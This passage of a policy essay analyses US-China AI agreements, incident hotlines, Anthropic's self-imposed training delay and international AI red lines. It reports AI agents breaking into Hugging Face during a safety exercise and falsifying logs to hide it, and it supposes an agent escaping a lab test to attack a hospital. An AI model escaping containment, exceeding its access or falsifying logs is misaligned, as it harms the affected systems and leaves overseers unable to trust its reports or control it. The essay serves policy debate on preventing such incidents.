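Bessent described a more definite result, saying both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control and does not mention any military agreement. If Beijing has not announced the promise, breaking it would carry little audience cost. The wording is also loose enough that an officer who takes two seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a machine would count as "involved".

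The summit went ahead even though the Commerce Department had issued its rule on renting chips abroad only three days earlier. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi gave Trump a rare airport welcome and a hug, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### Four levels of cooperation

These agreements are easier to judge by what they require a government to give up.

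| Level | What a government gives up | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Officials' time | Agreed in May and September, and the leaders discussed AI in November |
| Notifying | Some secrecy about accidents | Channel agreed in September, with no published threshold or procedure |
| Sharing safety methods | Some knowledge of how it tests models and what they can do | The United States expected it, but China's summary did not list it |
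| Limiting capability | Part of its lead, or of its chance to catch up | No agreement, only Trump's undefined "guardrails" |

The agreement on human involvement in military decisions is hard to place on this scale because it restricts how armed forces use AI but lets both sides keep building better systems.

Talking requires almost no trust, because a government can decide what to reveal and loses little more than time if the other side is insincere.

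Governments need little trust to warn each other, because the one sending the warning often benefits from it. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in a Chinese laboratory and breaks into an American hospital's computers. If the Americans find the intrusion themselves, there is a 10% chance that they will mistake it for an attack and respond in a way that does China 100 units of harm. A prompt warning cuts that chance to 2% but does China 3 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrecy. If the Americans are sure to notice the intrusion, China loses 5 units on average with a warning and 10 without one, so it should send the warning even if it expects none in return.

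However, if the Americans have less than a 50% chance of noticing, China's expected loss from silence is less than 5, so it does better to say nothing. A hotline that relies on self-interest will therefore work best for accidents that are hard to hide, although the hidden ones may reveal the most about how AI systems escape control.

The side that receives a warning also has to believe it, since a real attacker could claim its attack was an accident. An early warning is more convincing, because an attacker would rarely reveal an intrusion that its victim had not noticed. Computer logs could also help, but they are not always reliable. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs.

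The channel is most likely to be used for such accidents. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a warning. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm.

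The U.S. and Chinese governments have not published an alert threshold. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they also have not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

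Sharing safety methods requires more trust, because a test that measures how well a model can hack may also help a rival train a model to hack better. Bharath Reddy, of the Takshashila Institution in India, still thinks common testing methods are possible. He notes in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* that a Chinese safety framework published on 14 September supports cooperation on them. Common methods could also help the two governments notify each other of incidents by giving them the same definition of a reportable incident.

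Reddy suggests that the two countries could regulate who may use powerful models instead of limiting what the models can do. Companies would check the identity of anyone who wanted to use a model with strong hacking abilities. As with bioweapons, each government has its own reason to keep such a tool from criminals. But a developer cannot check who uses a model that anyone can download, so China would have to keep its most capable models closed. Reddy reports that Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models.

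The commitment problem is worst for limits on capability, and there the two governments have agreed on nothing.

### A first step, or the most that the rivalry permits?

Optimists think small agreements prepare the way for larger ones. Before the Shenzhen summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest result could be a foundation for future cooperation. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts could make stability between the two countries more durable than the personal relationship between their leaders.

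Washington and Moscow set a good precedent in 1963, when they agreed in June to set up their hotline and signed the partial test ban less than two months later. Both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, in which the two governments had found slow communication dangerous, so they had reason to accept both. The hotline did not produce the ban, since they had been negotiating over tests for years.

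Pessimists think the United States and China have agreed to what is easy and will stop there. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. In his view, America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Reddy reaches a similar conclusion and argues that companies cannot slow down because they fear their competitors, while countries cannot restrain them because they fear falling behind other countries.

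The evidence so far fits the pessimistic view better. Between May and November the two governments promised a dialogue, then a channel, then guardrails, but they have not published rules for operating any of them. At the briefing where he announced the guardrails, Trump also said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad. That would rule out the foreign sites that Plan A uses to make a limit enforceable.

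Six months is a short time in diplomacy, though. If the channel is a first step, the governments should soon name people to run it and agree on what they must report. They could do both without slowing AI development, so a failure to do so would be strong evidence for McGuire's view.

### Does restraint spread between companies?

When a company limits itself, it tests whether its rivals will do the same without a treaty. Anthropic has tried this twice since September, with different results.

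Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI soon responded with a matching promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with these evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

Amodei calls this sort of imitation a "race to the top". He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. This is a plausible way for good practices to spread, since companies compete hard for talented staff.

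Mowshowitz calls the promise excellent but says neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. The same trade-off between access and secrecy makes governments wary of inspectors.

Anthropic committed to more in its second attempt. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

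The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. An effect this small is not surprising, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and can use what it learns when training resumes. Its rivals are also still working, and if one of them reaches a dangerous capability first, Anthropic's delay will not have postponed it.

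The delay could matter more as a signal to other companies. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, rational firms may keep racing because each suspects that the other would never stop. Giving up six weeks is some evidence that a company would stop. No rival had apparently announced a matching delay by early December, but that was less than a week after Amodei's announcement, so it is too early to say that none will.

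Rival companies have copied a promise to let outsiders evaluate their models, but not a promise to slow down. Like governments, companies seem to find it easier to accept scrutiny than to slow down. An evaluator takes up some staff time and learns some secrets, while a company that goes six weeks without training a new model could lose its place among the leaders.

Some critics think Anthropic's proposals serve its own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei first called for pacing, and it wanted the government to require testing and auditing that the company already carried out. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

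Karpf is right that Anthropic would gain from rules like these, since its rivals would have to change more. The criticism fits the November measures less well, because a company that delays its own training and releases mostly harms itself. But six weeks is not very long, and a delay is easier for a company that is ahead than for one that is behind. If Anthropic kept up a longer delay while a rival was overtaking it, that would be much better evidence of its motives.

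Amodei says his race to the top works best when Anthropic leads, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to move faster as well as to be more careful. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if Anthropic's safety standards are good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate" and that the tradeoff is a bad one.

He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first and partly because of AI's benefits. His answer matters because only the first reason is a commitment problem. Reliable verification could remove the fear that China would continue, but someone who wants the technology soon would still have a reason to oppose a pause.

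### Red lines without a response

Scientists, campaigners and some governments have tried to write shared red lines. Chinese and Western researchers wrote the most specific ones at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They signed a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It also should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross those lines. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

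This shows that experts in the two countries can agree on which dangers to worry about. But Bengio and Yao cannot commit their governments, and the scientists did not have to give up anything their countries wanted.

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic who signed as individuals. They asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but left the choice of lines to the negotiators. With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement. In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for international cooperation on AI in his speech to the General Assembly, according to The Indian Express.

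Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

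Across the three, signatories with more power to keep a promise seem to accept a vaguer one. The scientists named specific acts that no AI system should perform. The companies and governments in Paris agreed mainly to test and to notify, neither of which limits what they can build. The Paris Call could still be useful if it gets OpenAI and Anthropic to warn each other about incidents, because an agent that escapes from one company may well attack another's systems.

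None of the three sets out a response to a violation. The agents' actions at Hugging Face resemble two of the things the Beijing scientists wanted to rule out, but may not have caused enough damage to count under the scientists' wording. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether they counted, and the scientists' statement did not set out what should happen if they did.
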